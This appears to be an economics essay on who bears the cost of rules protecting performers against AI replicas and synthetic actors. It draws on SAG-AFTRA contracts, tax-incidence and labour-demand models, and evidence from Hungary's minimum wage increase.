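# Who bears the cost of worker protections against AI replacement

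## What the protections require and who could end up paying

Since 2023, performers' unions and some legislatures have set rules, and sometimes prices, for using artificial intelligence in place of human performers. One of the simplest rules is in the 2025 contract between SAG-AFTRA, the American screen and broadcast performers' union, and the large video game companies. When a company uses an AI copy of an actor's voice to speak lines the actor never recorded, it must pay the actor a session fee for every 300 lines. A line counts as about ten words, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025), so one fee covers about 3,000 words.

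The game company pays the fee, but over the next few years it can shift or avoid the expense by charging more for the game, offering the actor less for the original recording, or finding a voice for which it owes no fee. Economists who study taxes distinguish between statutory incidence, which is who has the legal duty to pay, and economic incidence, which is who bears the actual loss after prices, wages, hiring and profits have adjusted. Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, illustrate the difference with the American payroll tax. The law splits the tax evenly between employers and employees, but the standard view among economists is that employees bear all of it, since employers make up their half by paying lower wages.

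The usual rule is that the side of a market that finds it harder to change its behaviour bears more of the cost (the next section gives the formulas). Economists do not treat this rule as settled. *Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) reviews mounting evidence against it, including evidence that who has the legal duty to pay can affect who bears the cost.

A replica fee also differs from a tax because it goes to the performer rather than the government. The performer may then lose part of it through lower pay or less work, but can still gain overall even when those losses offset much of the fee.

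### The possible payers

The protected performers may bear some of the cost themselves, because a studio that expects to owe replica fees can offer less for the recording session. The game contract blocks the most direct way of doing this. By March 2025, according to a comparison of bargaining texts that SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, both sides had agreed that employers could not credit replica payments against an actor's other pay. That language does not stop a company from opening with a lower offer to an actor who earns more than the union minimum. An actor already at the minimum cannot take a cut, so the company would have to save by booking fewer sessions or fewer actors.

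Adjacent workers are people whose work is affected by a protection that does not cover them, such as non-union and foreign performers, dubbing actors, newcomers and crew. If a producer moves a shoot abroad to escape the terms of an American union contract, the camera operators and drivers who would have worked on it lose those jobs. Variety lists "elaborate union agreements" and the high cost of living among the reasons why everything costs more in Los Angeles, and notes that other places offer more generous incentives. A protection can also benefit adjacent workers, as when a company hires a non-union actor to avoid using a union actor's replica.

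Consumers pay if a game publisher or streaming service adds the fee to its prices. The fraction of a cost increase that reaches buyers this way is called the pass-through.

Owners bear any cost that no one else absorbs. For a studio's shareholders, that means lower profit on the game or film. An AI company's owners can also earn less. For example, a firm that licenses synthetic voices to studios and must pay the actor behind each voice has a smaller profit margin if the studios refuse to pay more.

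### Replicas, synthetics, scale and residuals

A rule creates costs only for what it covers. A digital replica is an AI-generated copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness that a producer uses to create new performances. The definition excludes older tools, and the game contract's new duties do not apply to noise reduction, pitch adjustment and similar processing, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

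Studios make most film and television replicas by scanning or recording actors they have hired. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, says that the studio owns the replica but, under the contract, cannot use it on another project without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

An independently created digital replica comes from outside that employment. In film, the term covers a replica that was not made for a picture the actor was working on and that a producer uses in a picture where the actor has no other job. An actor might own such a replica and license it. The game contract applies the term to replicas built from non-union recordings or generated by typing a performer's name into a generative AI system.

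The 2026 film and television contract defines a synthetic as an AI-generated figure that gives the clear impression of being a human performer, in a role for which the producer has hired no human. A figure does not qualify if it is recognisable as a real person or if a real person supplies its voice. New York's advertising law has a similar definition without the voice condition, so an AI-generated spokeswoman voiced by a human actor would count as synthetic under that law but not under the film contract.

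Scale is the minimum pay rate in a union contract. Residuals are further payments to performers when a producer reuses a work or releases it in a new market.

When a protection raises the cost of some ways of getting work done, producers have a reason to look for ways it does not cover. During the game negotiations in March 2025, the union objected that under the employers' definition, a voice blended from several actors might not count as a replica of any of them, and so might require neither consent nor payment.

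### What each protection does to costs

The lightest kind of protection gives performers a right to refuse but doesn't set a price. According to a summary on Mondaq, a company that wants an independently created replica under the game contract needs the performer's consent, and the two sides bargain freely over the rate for most uses. A famous actor can demand a large sum or block the project, while an unknown one may sign for very little because the company has other voices to choose from. The producer also has to describe the intended use in writing and get permission again if the use changes. British actors won a similar right in November 2026. *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that under a new deal, producers get permission for one specific project, where they could previously obtain "blanket consent" to an actor's replica.

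A replica price floor goes further by requiring a minimum payment for each use. The 2026 film and television contract sets the minimum for an independently created replica at a live performer's day rate, and adds residuals wherever a live performer would have earned them. The previous contract left the pay to bargaining, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The floor affects actors who would have accepted less, not stars who already earn more. Producers no longer save on those actors' daily wages, but they still save on travel, make-up and time on set.

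The same contract restricts synthetics. Producers agree not to cast one in a human role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture, and the union may seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. No fee is due in advance. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined, and that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects a dispute over a synthetic to take about a month. The producer's cost is therefore delay and legal risk. A fee would transfer money from the producer to a performer, whereas a month of idle preparation costs the producer money without paying anyone else. Before the talks, observers expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, which would have required a payment into a fund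 equal to what a union actor would have earned in the role. The studios rejected it, arguing that their use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers who know that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer to disclose it conspicuously. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The label itself costs almost nothing. Any significant cost comes from viewers thinking less of the product when they see the label, and live performers gain work only if advertisers fear that reaction. Audio advertisements are exempt, so a radio commercial can use a synthetic voice without disclosing it.

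The last kind is a right to withhold a replica during a strike. The 2026 film contract bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to work. This costs the studio nothing when there is no strike. During a strike, it raises the studio's costs and so makes refusing a pay demand more expensive. Any effect would therefore show up in the next general pay deal, where nobody would count it as a cost of AI rules. The game contract has a weaker version, since a replica already built into a game to generate speech during play can keep doing so through a strike.

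### Why the incidence is hard to see

To measure who paid for a protection, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. That is difficult for any rule, and especially for protections against AI replacement.

The protections are very new. Actors ratified the first film and television contract with AI terms on 5 December 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023), and the game contract followed in July 2025. New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences*, 2026). The second film contract began on 1 July 2026, after members approved it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. Its rule on consent for AI dubbing covers only pictures that start shooting from July 2027. Pay also provides little evidence of what the protections cost performers. Minimum rates in the new film contract rise by 3% a year, but nobody can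 observe the rise that the union would have won had it asked for nothing on AI.

Meanwhile AI was taking work from the same people. In a 2026 survey by the National Association of Voice Actors, 21% of respondents said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, six points more than a year earlier, as KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* reports. The figure is rough. The National Association of Voice Actors' *The State of Voiceover* (2026) explains that the 1,379 responses came through social media posts, voice actors' Facebook groups and the association's own mailing list, and actors who had lost work may have been keener to answer. Others may have lost work without knowing why. Some clients told respondents that a synthetic voice was replacing them because it was faster and cheaper, while others stopped sending work with little or no notice.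 When the work just stopped, neither the actor nor an economist with the actor's invoices could tell whether the client left because AI had become good or because a new rule had made the actor's services more expensive.

Strikes and a long slump make the deal's effect on employment even harder to see. SAG-AFTRA members refused game work under the contract from July 2024 until the following summer, a stoppage TRT World called "near year-long", so a comparison of employment just before and just after the deal would mostly pick up the strike. On-location filming in Los Angeles fell from 23,480 shoot days in 2024 to 19,694 in 2025, according to FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. Masunaga (2026), writing in the Los Angeles Times, attributes the decline to production leaving for other states and countries, the after-effects of the pandemic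 and the 2023 strikes, and cuts in studio spending. Filming fell another 4.8% in the third quarter of 2026, although California had by then enlarged its filming tax credit (Fuster, 2026, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*).

Most of these causes are older than the AI clauses. According to a county analysis cited in Hall (2026), *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, theatrical film production fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, a period that began four years before the first AI clause. Such totals can't support either a studio executive's claim that union AI terms caused the job losses or a union official's reply that the terms eliminated no jobs.

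### Shifted costs and unpaid uses

A protection is not necessarily unjustified because its cost moves from studios to someone else. Where a company could copy a voice without asking or paying, the performer was already bearing a cost, and the rule may only have ended that. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, gathered 569 recorded incidents and more than a thousand first-hand reports of harm from voice generation. They argue that voice actors may face disproportionate risks, whereas celebrities such as Scarlett Johansson may benefit from legal recourse and the cooperation of platforms. If a fee for copying an actor's voice makes a game slightly more expensive, its buyers lose a discount that came at the actor's expense and without the actor's consent.

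A camera operator who loses a job because a shoot moved abroad gained nothing from anyone's cloned voice, so that loss deserves more weight. For the protected performers, any accounting has to include the right to refuse a replica as well as the change in pay. An actor may well prefer to accept a little less for a recording session in return for being able to stop the recording from being turned into a replica for the sequel, but a study that looked only at session fees would count that actor as worse off.

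## Two models for predicting where the cost lands

An actor who takes a lower session fee in return for control over a replica is paying for that control out of wages. Economists have studied this trade mostly through mandated benefits, such as health insurance that the law requires employers to provide. In 1989 Lawrence Summers argued that workers who value such a benefit will accept lower pay to get it, so fewer jobs disappear than if the government taxed employers and bought the benefit itself.

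Summers's account fits protections that come with hiring a person, such as a right to refuse a replica. It fits a replica price floor less well, because a producer owes the floor price for using a copy in place of a live performer. Theory on how employers choose between labour and machines applies to that case, and it predicts either more or less live work depending on the conditions.

### A benefit that comes with the job

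A right costs the employer c for each hour of work. For a right to refuse a replica, c is the saving the studio had expected from copying the actor freely. The worker values the right at αc, so if α = 0.6, a right that costs the employer a dollar is worth 60 cents to the worker. Employers buy d fewer hours for each extra dollar an hour of labour costs them, and workers offer s fewer hours for each dollar less an hour of work is worth to them.

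Now let the wage change by Δw. An hour costs the employer c + Δw more than before, so employers cut d(c + Δw) hours. The same hour is worth αc + Δw more to the worker, so workers offer s(αc + Δw) more hours, or fewer if the wage falls by more than the right is worth. The wage settles where the two changes in hours agree:

−d(c + Δw) = s(αc + Δw)

Solving for Δw gives the rest:

- The wage changes by −c(d + αs)/(d + s).
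- The employer's remaining cost per hour is cs(1 − α)/(d + s).
- Hours fall by cds(1 − α)/(d + s).

The worker's net loss per hour is cd(1 − α)/(d + s). Employer and worker split (1 − α)c, the part of the cost that the worker doesn't value, and the side that reacts less to price bears the larger share. *The Incidence of Mandated Employer-Provided Insurance* (Gruber and Krueger, 1991) derives the same wage result using elasticities (percentage responses) instead of slopes.

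Suppose the right costs the employer $10 an hour, the worker values it at $6, and employers and workers are equally responsive to wage changes. The wage falls by $8. The employer spends $10 on the right but saves $8 on wages, for a net cost of $2 an hour. The worker gives up $8 in wages for something worth $6, for a net loss of $2 an hour. The table varies the assumptions one at a time, with d set at 100 hours per dollar.

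| Case (c = $10) | Wage | Employer's extra cost | Worker's net position | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.6, equal slopes | −$8 | $2 | −$2 | 200 |
| α = 0, as with a payroll tax | −$5 | $5 | −$5 | 500 |
| α = 1, worker values the full cost | −$10 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| α = 0.6, workers leave very readily | −$6 | $4 | $0 | 400 |
| α = 0.6, workers stay at any wage | −$10 | $0 | −$4 | 0 |
| α = 0.6, wage cannot fall | $0 | $10 | +$6 if still hired | 1,000 |

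A large fall in pay can leave a worker only slightly worse off. When workers value the right at its full cost, their pay falls by the whole $10 and nobody is worse off.

The value of α depends on the protection. A replica fee is cash, so if the actor is sure to receive it, α is close to 1 and the model predicts that session pay falls by about the amount of the fee. An actor who doubts that the studio will ever use the replica, or who needs the money now, will value the fee at less than its full amount. A right to refuse could be worth more to the actor than it costs the employer, because a replica might also compete with the actor for jobs with other employers. At α = 1.2 and equal slopes, the wage falls by $11, and the employer and the worker each gain $1.

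If both sides gain from the right, they should have agreed to it without a law or a union. Gruber (1994), in *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, accepts this logic and concludes that where workers fully value a missing benefit, some market failure must have kept it out of their pay packages. For health insurance, the usual explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager for cover are those who cost most to insure. For performers, the obstacle is more likely to be competition with each other, because an actor who asks for a no-copying clause may lose the booking to one who doesn't.

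The wage offset also requires that workers get the benefit only by taking the job. Gruber and Krueger point out that if people without jobs receive equally good insurance, the benefit gives nobody a reason to work for less. The same reasoning applies to a likeness law that protects every resident against cloning from old public recordings. An actor has that right with or without the part, so the studio can't offer it in exchange for a lower fee.

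Studies differ on how much wages fall to offset the cost of a mandate. Gruber and Krueger found that the cost of workers' compensation, which insures workers against injuries on the job, came largely out of wages. In *The Labor-Market Impact of San Francisco's Employer-Benefit Mandate*, Dow, Dube and Colla (2017) found little evidence that earnings fell in the businesses most affected.

### When pay cannot fall

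The last row of the table describes an actor already at scale. The employer bears the full $10 on each hour it still buys, and it buys 1,000 fewer hours rather than 200 fewer. Actors who keep their bookings are $6 an hour better off. Those who lose them bear the cost of the protection through lost work, and more people compete for the remaining jobs because those jobs are more attractive.

Many actors fall between the extremes. An actor who earns $5 above scale can take a pay cut of at most $5. The employer then bears the other $5, hours fall by 500, and the actor is $1 better off while the work lasts. The same clause could lower a well-paid actor's fee, not change a scale actor's fee, and leave a newcomer without the part.

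Besides minimum pay, Gruber lists other possible obstacles: anti-discrimination law, workplace norms against paying groups differently, and union rules on relative pay. These matter most when a benefit raises the cost of employing one identifiable group, because the employer can avoid that cost by hiring someone from another group. An actor with a replica right costs more than an actor without one, so if a producer can hire either, the right may hurt the people it was meant to help. A union contract reduces this risk among its members by giving them all the same right, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a producer will choose a performer outside the contract.

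The union and the studios also renegotiate scale, the union's minimum pay, every few years. Studios that can't cut pay below scale can still pass the cost of the protections on to workers through a smaller rise at the next renewal.

### A charge on the substitute for labour

A price floor raises the cost of a replica, and the effect on live performers depends on how producers adjust.

The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall set out four rules for how strongly demand for an input, such as a type of labour, reacts to its price. As St John (2025), in *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand*, summarises them, demand reacts less when:

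- producers have no good substitute for the input;
- buyers of the final product keep buying when its price rises;
- the supply of alternative inputs is hard to expand;
- the input is a small part of total cost.

The economist John Hicks corrected the last rule in 1932. A small cost share protects demand for an input only if buyers of the product switch away more readily than producers switch inputs. Otherwise a small share makes the input easier to drop, because producers have plenty of other inputs to use instead. Under these rules, usually called the Hicks–Marshall rules, demand for replicas has little protection from a price floor where live actors or invented voices can do the same job.

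The effect on live performers comes from the cross-price version of the theory, which Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out. Assume that wages stay fixed, that doubling every input doubles output, and that producers pass the whole cost increase to buyers. Then, for a 1% rise in the cost of replicas:

change in live performers' hours (%) = replica cost share × (σ − η)

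The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of live work to replicas when the relative cost of the two changes by 1%. The elasticity of product demand, η (eta), is the percentage by which sales fall when the price of the film or game rises by 1%.

If replicas make up 10% of total cost, η is 1.5 and σ is 3, a 1% rise in replica costs raises the product's cost, and so its price, by 0.1%. Sales then fall by 0.15%, which reduces demand for every input, including live performers, by the same percentage. Producers also replace some replicas with live performers, which adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3% to live hours. Live hours therefore rise by 0.15% overall.

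With σ at 0.5, the second step adds only 0.05%, and live hours fall by 0.10%. The performers the floor was meant to protect get less work because the product is more expensive and producers have few uses for live actors where they had been using replicas. For example, a game might have actors record the leads and use replicas for thousands of incidental lines that would be too expensive to record. A fee on those lines would make the game smaller or more expensive and create hardly any recording sessions.

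Machines in general are closer to the second case. St John gives about 0.8 as a typical estimate of σ between capital and labour. With the other numbers unchanged, that would mean a loss of 0.07%. A cloned voice resembles the original far more than a machine tool resembles a worker, so σ for replicas is probably higher in small speaking parts. Nobody has published a good estimate of σ for any kind of performance.

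Under the same assumptions, each 1% rise in the cost of replicas reduces their use by (1 − share) × σ + share × η percent. At σ = 3 use falls by 2.85%, so if the fee is the whole cost of a replica, performers' total replica income drops by about 1.85%. At σ = 0.5 use falls by only 0.6%, and replica income rises by 0.4%. A floor therefore increases performers' live hours if replicas are close substitutes for live work, and their replica income if replicas are poor substitutes. With these numbers, both fall slightly when σ is between about 0.94 and 1.5.

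These percentages hold only for small changes, and a floor that lifts an unknown actor's replica fee to a full day rate is a large one. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2011) corrects Hicks's formula to account for cost shares changing as producers substitute. If replica costs double and σ stays at 3, an exact calculation gives a rise in live hours of about 6%, compared with 15% from the simple formula, because producers drop replicas and the remaining ones make up a smaller share of total cost. Even a price high enough to eliminate every replica would raise live hours by only about 8%. At σ = 0.5, doubling replica costs reduces live hours by about 8%.

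Replicas' share of a production's cost matters as much as the direction of the effect on live hours. When that share is 1%, a 10% rise in the price of replicas changes live hours by only 0.15% in the favourable case and 0.10% in the other, which is too small to detect in an industry's employment figures.

The fixed-wage assumption suits actors paid union scale, because more of them want work than find it. For an actor who is fully booked, extra demand would raise the fee rather than the hours worked.

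South Korea provides a rare test of a higher charge on a substitute for labour. In 2018 it cut the tax credit that large firms could claim on automation from 7% to 3%. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that robot installations then fell sharply in industries with many affected firms, and that affected firms employed more people. Firms with easy access to finance moved away from robots and hired, while firms short of finance cut their investment overall. ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes taxing robots, reports that installations fell 28% relative to the same industries in Japan and that the average effect on employment was statistically insignificant. Both accounts agree that firms with money to spare did the hiring. This is bad news for performers who hope a replica fee will bring work back at small studios, which may cut their budgets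 instead.

### Crew and other adjacent workers

A film uses many kinds of labour, and the formula extends to each. Harasztosi and Lindner's *Who pays for the minimum wage?* derives a version in which each input has its own elasticity of substitution with the input whose price has risen. For crew, the change in hours is the replica cost share × (σ between crew and replicas − η).

The effect differs across the crew. A replica needs no make-up, driver or trailer, so the people who supply those things compete with replicas much as the actor does. If their σ is 2, a 10% rise in replica costs adds 0.5% to their hours. A composer's work is the same whether the lead is live or copied. With σ at zero, the composer's hours fall 1.5%, entirely because output falls. An effects artist who fits replicas into scenes works alongside them, so σ can be negative, meaning that less use of replicas reduces the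 artist's hours even at the same output. At σ = −1, those hours fall 2.5%. Hamermesh reports that skilled labour and machinery are complements of this kind.

Performers outside the contract stand to gain the most, since the floor makes their rivals more expensive without changing their own pay. Dubbing actors are in a similar position when a charge falls on AI dubs of the original actor's voice. A floor on replicas of established voices may open small parts to newcomers, but a right that raises the cost of every actor working at scale may take some away.

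These effects apply to one industry. Hamermesh notes that for a whole economy at full employment, where output stays roughly constant, only the substitution part applies. A make-up artist who moves from films to theatre still has work, though possibly at lower pay and after a period without work.

### The cheapest uncovered alternative

Both models assume that the producer has a fixed set of options and adjusts at the margin. A producer can also move entirely outside the protection's reach, which limits how much the protection can cost.

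Suppose a game company can copy a performer's voice for $20 a scene, and a new rule adds a fee per scene, paid to the performer. The company could instead generate an invented voice, which the rule doesn't cover, for $70 a scene, including the revenue it would lose because the voice is worse. It would therefore pay a fee of up to $50 to keep using the copy. At a fee of $60, it switches to the invented voice, its cost rises by $50 a scene, and the performer gets nothing. The producer's extra cost is the fee or the difference in cost between the copy and the cheapest uncovered alternative, whichever is smaller. If a union pushes the fee above that difference, it loses the fee income.

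Who benefits from the switch depends on the cheapest alternative. If it is a live union actor, a fee above the gap creates a booking, which may be the aim. If it is an invented voice, the work goes to software. If it is a shoot in another country, the local crew lose their jobs along with the actor. Restricting synthetics makes invented voices more expensive to use, so a replica floor can be higher before it causes a switch. Better voice software makes them cheaper again, even if the contract stays the same.

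American agriculture went through a version of this in the 1960s. From 1942 the bracero programme brought seasonal workers from Mexico to American farms, almost half a million a year at its peak. The government ended it in 1964 to raise pay and employment for domestic farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros and detected no effect on the domestic labour market. NBER's summary of the research, *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), reports that average farm wages rose by roughly 14% between 1964 and 1969 in states that had used braceros, whether heavily or lightly, and by about 21% in states that had used none.

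The farmers had bought machines. The law had removed one cheap alternative to domestic workers but left this one open. Mechanisation sped up for tomatoes, sugar beets and cotton, and tomato and cotton output dipped only modestly and briefly. Where no advanced machine existed, production tended to fall further and stay down, because growers produced less instead of paying more. The comparison with performers is loose, since picking tomatoes is easier to specify than acting, but it suggests checking what else a producer can use before predicting that a restriction will bring jobs back.

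### Employers with power over pay

In Summers's model, competition among employers sets the wage. When a few studios do most of the hiring, they can pay an actor less than the actor's work brings in, and that margin can absorb some of the cost.

Suppose an hour of an actor's work adds $100 to a studio's revenue and the studio pays $80 for it. If a worker protection adds $10 to the cost of that hour and the union contract blocks a pay cut, the studio still makes $10 and has no reason to cut the hour. The studio's owners bear the cost, and hours don't fall until the added cost exceeds $20. A competitive employer already paying $100 would cut hours in response to the same $10 cost.

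The argument is strongest for middling performers, who earn too little to dictate terms but enough above the union minimum that it hasn't already squeezed the employer's margin. If the union had already won $95 for that hour, the employer would have only $5 left to absorb the cost. Where pay can fall, even a dominant employer will cut it by what the protection is worth to the worker. Minimum wage research is another reason for caution, because employers pass more of that cost into prices than simple models of employer power predict.

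### Pay as a fixed cost

The assumption of full pass-through is weakest for films and games. Harasztosi and Lindner derive it by assuming that a firm sets its price as a constant mark-up on the cost of making one more unit. That cost includes the cook's time for a restaurant meal, but not the actor's time for a game, because the company pays for the recording once, however many copies it sells.

Suppose a game sells two million copies at $70, and a replica rule adds $1 million to its voice budget. If $70 was the most profitable price before the rule, it still is, because the extra $1 million is the same however many copies sell. The publisher therefore has no reason to add 50 cents to the price of each copy to cover the cost. It earns $1 million less, and its owners bear the loss.

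The cost can still reach other people through the decision to make the game. A publisher whose expected profit falls from $5 million to $4 million will go ahead, but one that expected only $700,000 would now lose money and will cancel. The actors, programmers and would-be players then all lose something. A publisher can also trim the game, with fewer voiced characters or a shorter script. Buyers then pay the same price for less, which no price index will record as an increase.

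For a film studio, η in the second model therefore has more to do with how the number and size of productions respond to the cost of making each one than with how ticket sales respond to ticket prices. Streaming adds another step, because subscribers pay for the catalogue and no title has its own price. A fee that rose with use, such as one charged for each line a replica generates while people play a game, would behave more like the cook's wages and could well raise the price.

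Some costs are fixed per person. Scanning an actor and negotiating consent cost about the same for one day's work as for thirty, which gives producers a reason to hire fewer people for longer. In *The Efficiency of a Group-Specific Mandated Benefit*, Gruber (1992) found that when American states required health plans to cover childbirth, hours rose and employment fell in the group that benefited. The same pattern among performers would mean more work for those already cast and fewer openings for everyone else.

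### Predictions for the cases

The table applies both models, with these limits, to each type of protection. The entries for consumers are the hardest to test, because a film that was never made has no price to measure.

| Protection | Protected performers | Adjacent workers | Consumers | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse a replica, no set price | Above scale, lower pay that roughly matches the value of the right; at scale, fewer bookings | Non-union performers gain bookings; crew lose if shoots move | Almost no effect | The part of the cost that performers do not value, and more where scale blocks a pay cut |
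| Replica price floor | More live work if replicas are close substitutes; more replica income if they are poor ones; possibly neither in between | Make-up artists and drivers gain if live work rises; effects artists lose; performers outside the contract gain | Fewer or smaller titles; higher prices only where the fee rises with use | Lower profit per title, up to the gap with the cheapest uncovered alternative |
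| Restriction on synthetics | More live work where synthetics are close substitutes, but no payment | Crew gain from live shoots and lose if production moves abroad | Fewer or smaller titles | Delay and legal risk |
| Disclosure of synthetics in advertising | More live work only if the label puts viewers off | The same, since the law ignores union membership | Almost no effect on prices | Lost sales, or the extra cost of live performers |
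| Right to withhold a replica during a strike | Higher general pay at the next deal | Crew gain or lose with the length of strikes | Little effect | A more expensive settlement |

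## Minimum wages: who paid in Hungary, and when machines took the work

Economists know much more about who pays for minimum wages than about who pays for protections against AI, partly because a restaurant meal has a price before and after a minimum wage rise, whereas a cancelled film never has one. Tax offices also hold the accounts of thousands of employers that had to raise pay on the same day, and of others that already paid more. Harasztosi and Lindner used such accounts to track jobs, prices, machinery and profits through one very large minimum wage increase in Hungary.

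### A minimum wage that nearly doubled

In April 2000 the Hungarian government announced that the monthly minimum wage would rise from 25,500 forints to 40,000 in January 2001, and it promised 50,000 for 2002. The two steps raised it from $91 to $179, and from about 35% of the median private-sector wage to 55%. The unions had asked for a 13% rise, and both they and the employers opposed the plan because they feared job losses. The government lost the 2002 election, but its successor kept the increase.

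Researchers can learn more from a lasting near-doubling of the minimum wage than from a small or temporary rise, which firms may put up with without changing anything. The larger, lasting rise gives firms a reason to reorganise or close.

Harasztosi and Lindner worked with the tax records of about 19,500 firms that had at least five employees. For each firm they calculated the share of workers who earned less than the coming 2002 minimum. Where they had no individual wages, they predicted that share from the firm's average labour cost. For the average firm it was 43%. They then estimated, separately for each year:

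change since 2000 (%) = α + β × share of workers affected + controls

β is the gap between a firm whose whole staff earned less than the new minimum and a firm with no such workers. The controls include the firm's age, exports and earlier profits. A firm that closed counts as having lost all its jobs. The method assumes that both kinds of firm would have developed alike without the increase. In the two years before the increase, their employment had changed by almost exactly the same percentage.

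By 2002 the fully exposed firms had 7.6% fewer jobs than the unexposed ones, relative to where each had started, and by 2004 they had 10% fewer. By the same comparison, their average wage was 54% higher, so each 10% rise in the wage reduced jobs by about 1.8%. Of about 290,000 minimum-wage workers in Hungary, roughly 30,000 lost their jobs and 260,000 saw their pay rise by about 60%. Low-paid workers as a group therefore earned considerably more.

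### How the accounts divide the bill

A company's profit is its revenue minus what it spends on materials, labour, depreciation (the wearing out of its equipment) and minor items. Materials here means everything the firm buys in, including services. Harasztosi and Lindner rearranged this identity to put labour on one side:

rise in labour cost = (rise in revenue − rise in materials − rise in minor items) + (fall in profit − rise in depreciation)

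The first bracketed term is the extra money from customers that was left after the firm paid its suppliers, and the second is what the owners gave up. The table shows the estimated differences between a fully exposed firm and an unexposed one, per 100 forints of revenue in 2000.

| Change since 2000 | By 2002 | By 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +6.6 | +3.6 |
| Materials | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| Minor items | +0.5 | +0.5 |
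| **Extra money from customers** | **2.8** | **1.7** |
| Profit | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Depreciation | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| **Given up by owners** | **1.0** | **0.5** |
| **Rise in labour cost** | **3.8** | **2.1** |
| Share paid by customers | 74% | 77% |
| Share paid by owners | 26% | 23% |

The 2004 figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. Customers paid about three-quarters of the cost and owners about a quarter. The owners' share, 1.1 forints, was still a serious loss, at around 30% of the average firm's profit. Lindner told the American Economic Association that he had expected owners to pay most of the cost and that his "priors shifted a lot".

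The split is imprecise. The 2004 revenue figure of 3.6 has a standard error of 1.8, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to seven. When Harasztosi and Lindner compared firms only with others in the same detailed industry, the estimated share paid by customers was nearly 100%. They trust that version less because it leaves out changes that affected a whole industry. "Customers" also includes other companies, which may have passed the cost on again or absorbed it. The split covers only the extra money that employers paid out, so it excludes the cost to the 30,000 people who lost their jobs.

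A firm's revenue can rise because it charges more or because it sells more. Harasztosi and Lindner had price data on about half the manufacturing firms. By 2004 fully exposed manufacturers had raised prices 10.8% more than unexposed ones, roughly the increase needed to recover the whole rise in labour costs. Their revenue rose less than their prices, so they were selling fewer goods.

The higher prices fell fairly evenly on Hungarian households at every income level. Goods and services produced by minimum-wage workers made up about 4.5% of spending in the poorest tenth of households and 4.2% in the richest. The minimum wage increase therefore moved money from consumers in general to low-paid workers.

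### Machines, and customers who could go elsewhere

Fully exposed firms also bought equipment. Their capital stock grew 15% more than that of unexposed firms by 2002 and 27% more by 2004. Three-quarters of the job losses came in the first two years, before firms had finished investing.

From these figures Harasztosi and Lindner estimated an elasticity of substitution of 3.35 between capital and low-wage workers, far above the 1.25 that an earlier study had found between capital and labour as a whole. Machines seem to replace low-paid work more easily than other work. Yet only one affected worker in ten lost a job. Capital made up only about 8% of the average firm's costs, so even a large percentage increase in it replaced few people. Materials made up another 74% of costs but hardly replaced workers at all (an elasticity of 0.03).

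Job losses varied a great deal between industries because customers responded differently to higher prices. Ease of automation varied little. The table shows what happened by 2004 for each 10% rise in labour costs. The last column is the estimated percentage fall in sales when a firm raises its price by 1%.

| Firms | Jobs | Revenue | Customers' response to a 1% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.3% | +0.8% | −0.1% |
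| Local services and shops | about −1% | +1.1% | close to zero |
| Manufacturing | −3.1% | −0.5% | −1.0% |
| Industries open to foreign trade | −4.9% | −1.7% | −1.3% |
| Firms earning at least 40% of revenue from exports | −8.4% | −6.5% | −3.6% |

A café in Budapest could raise its prices because nearby cafés had to raise theirs too. An exporter lost orders when it raised its prices, because its foreign competitors didn't have to pay the Hungarian minimum wage. In Harasztosi and Lindner's model, lost sales account for about two-thirds of job losses at exporters but less than a tenth at the average firm, where most job losses come from replacing workers with machines.

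They also argue that employer power over pay cannot explain why so few jobs disappeared. If Hungarian employers had been paying workers well below what their work brought in, lightly affected firms would have kept all their workers and heavily affected firms would have cut many. Instead, job losses rose in a straight line with the share of workers affected. This evidence covers Hungarian firms in general, and a handful of studios may well have more power over actors than a café has over its waiters.

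### Owners, landlords and diners in other places

In Hungary the owners' loss was modest, but the data don't show how rich the owners were. Drucker, Mazirov and Neumark (2019), in *Who Pays for and Who Benefits from Minimum Wage Increases*, examined owners' incomes using Israeli tax records from the years around a large increase. Company profits fell. Companies that relied heavily on minimum-wage workers bore most of the cost and cut their workforces more. Their owners were also the poorest of the business owners, and profits fell more for owners with lower incomes. Counting spouses' earnings further narrowed the income gap between owners and minimum-wage workers, since owners' spouses earned less than the owners, while minimum-wage workers' spouses tended to earn more than the workers.

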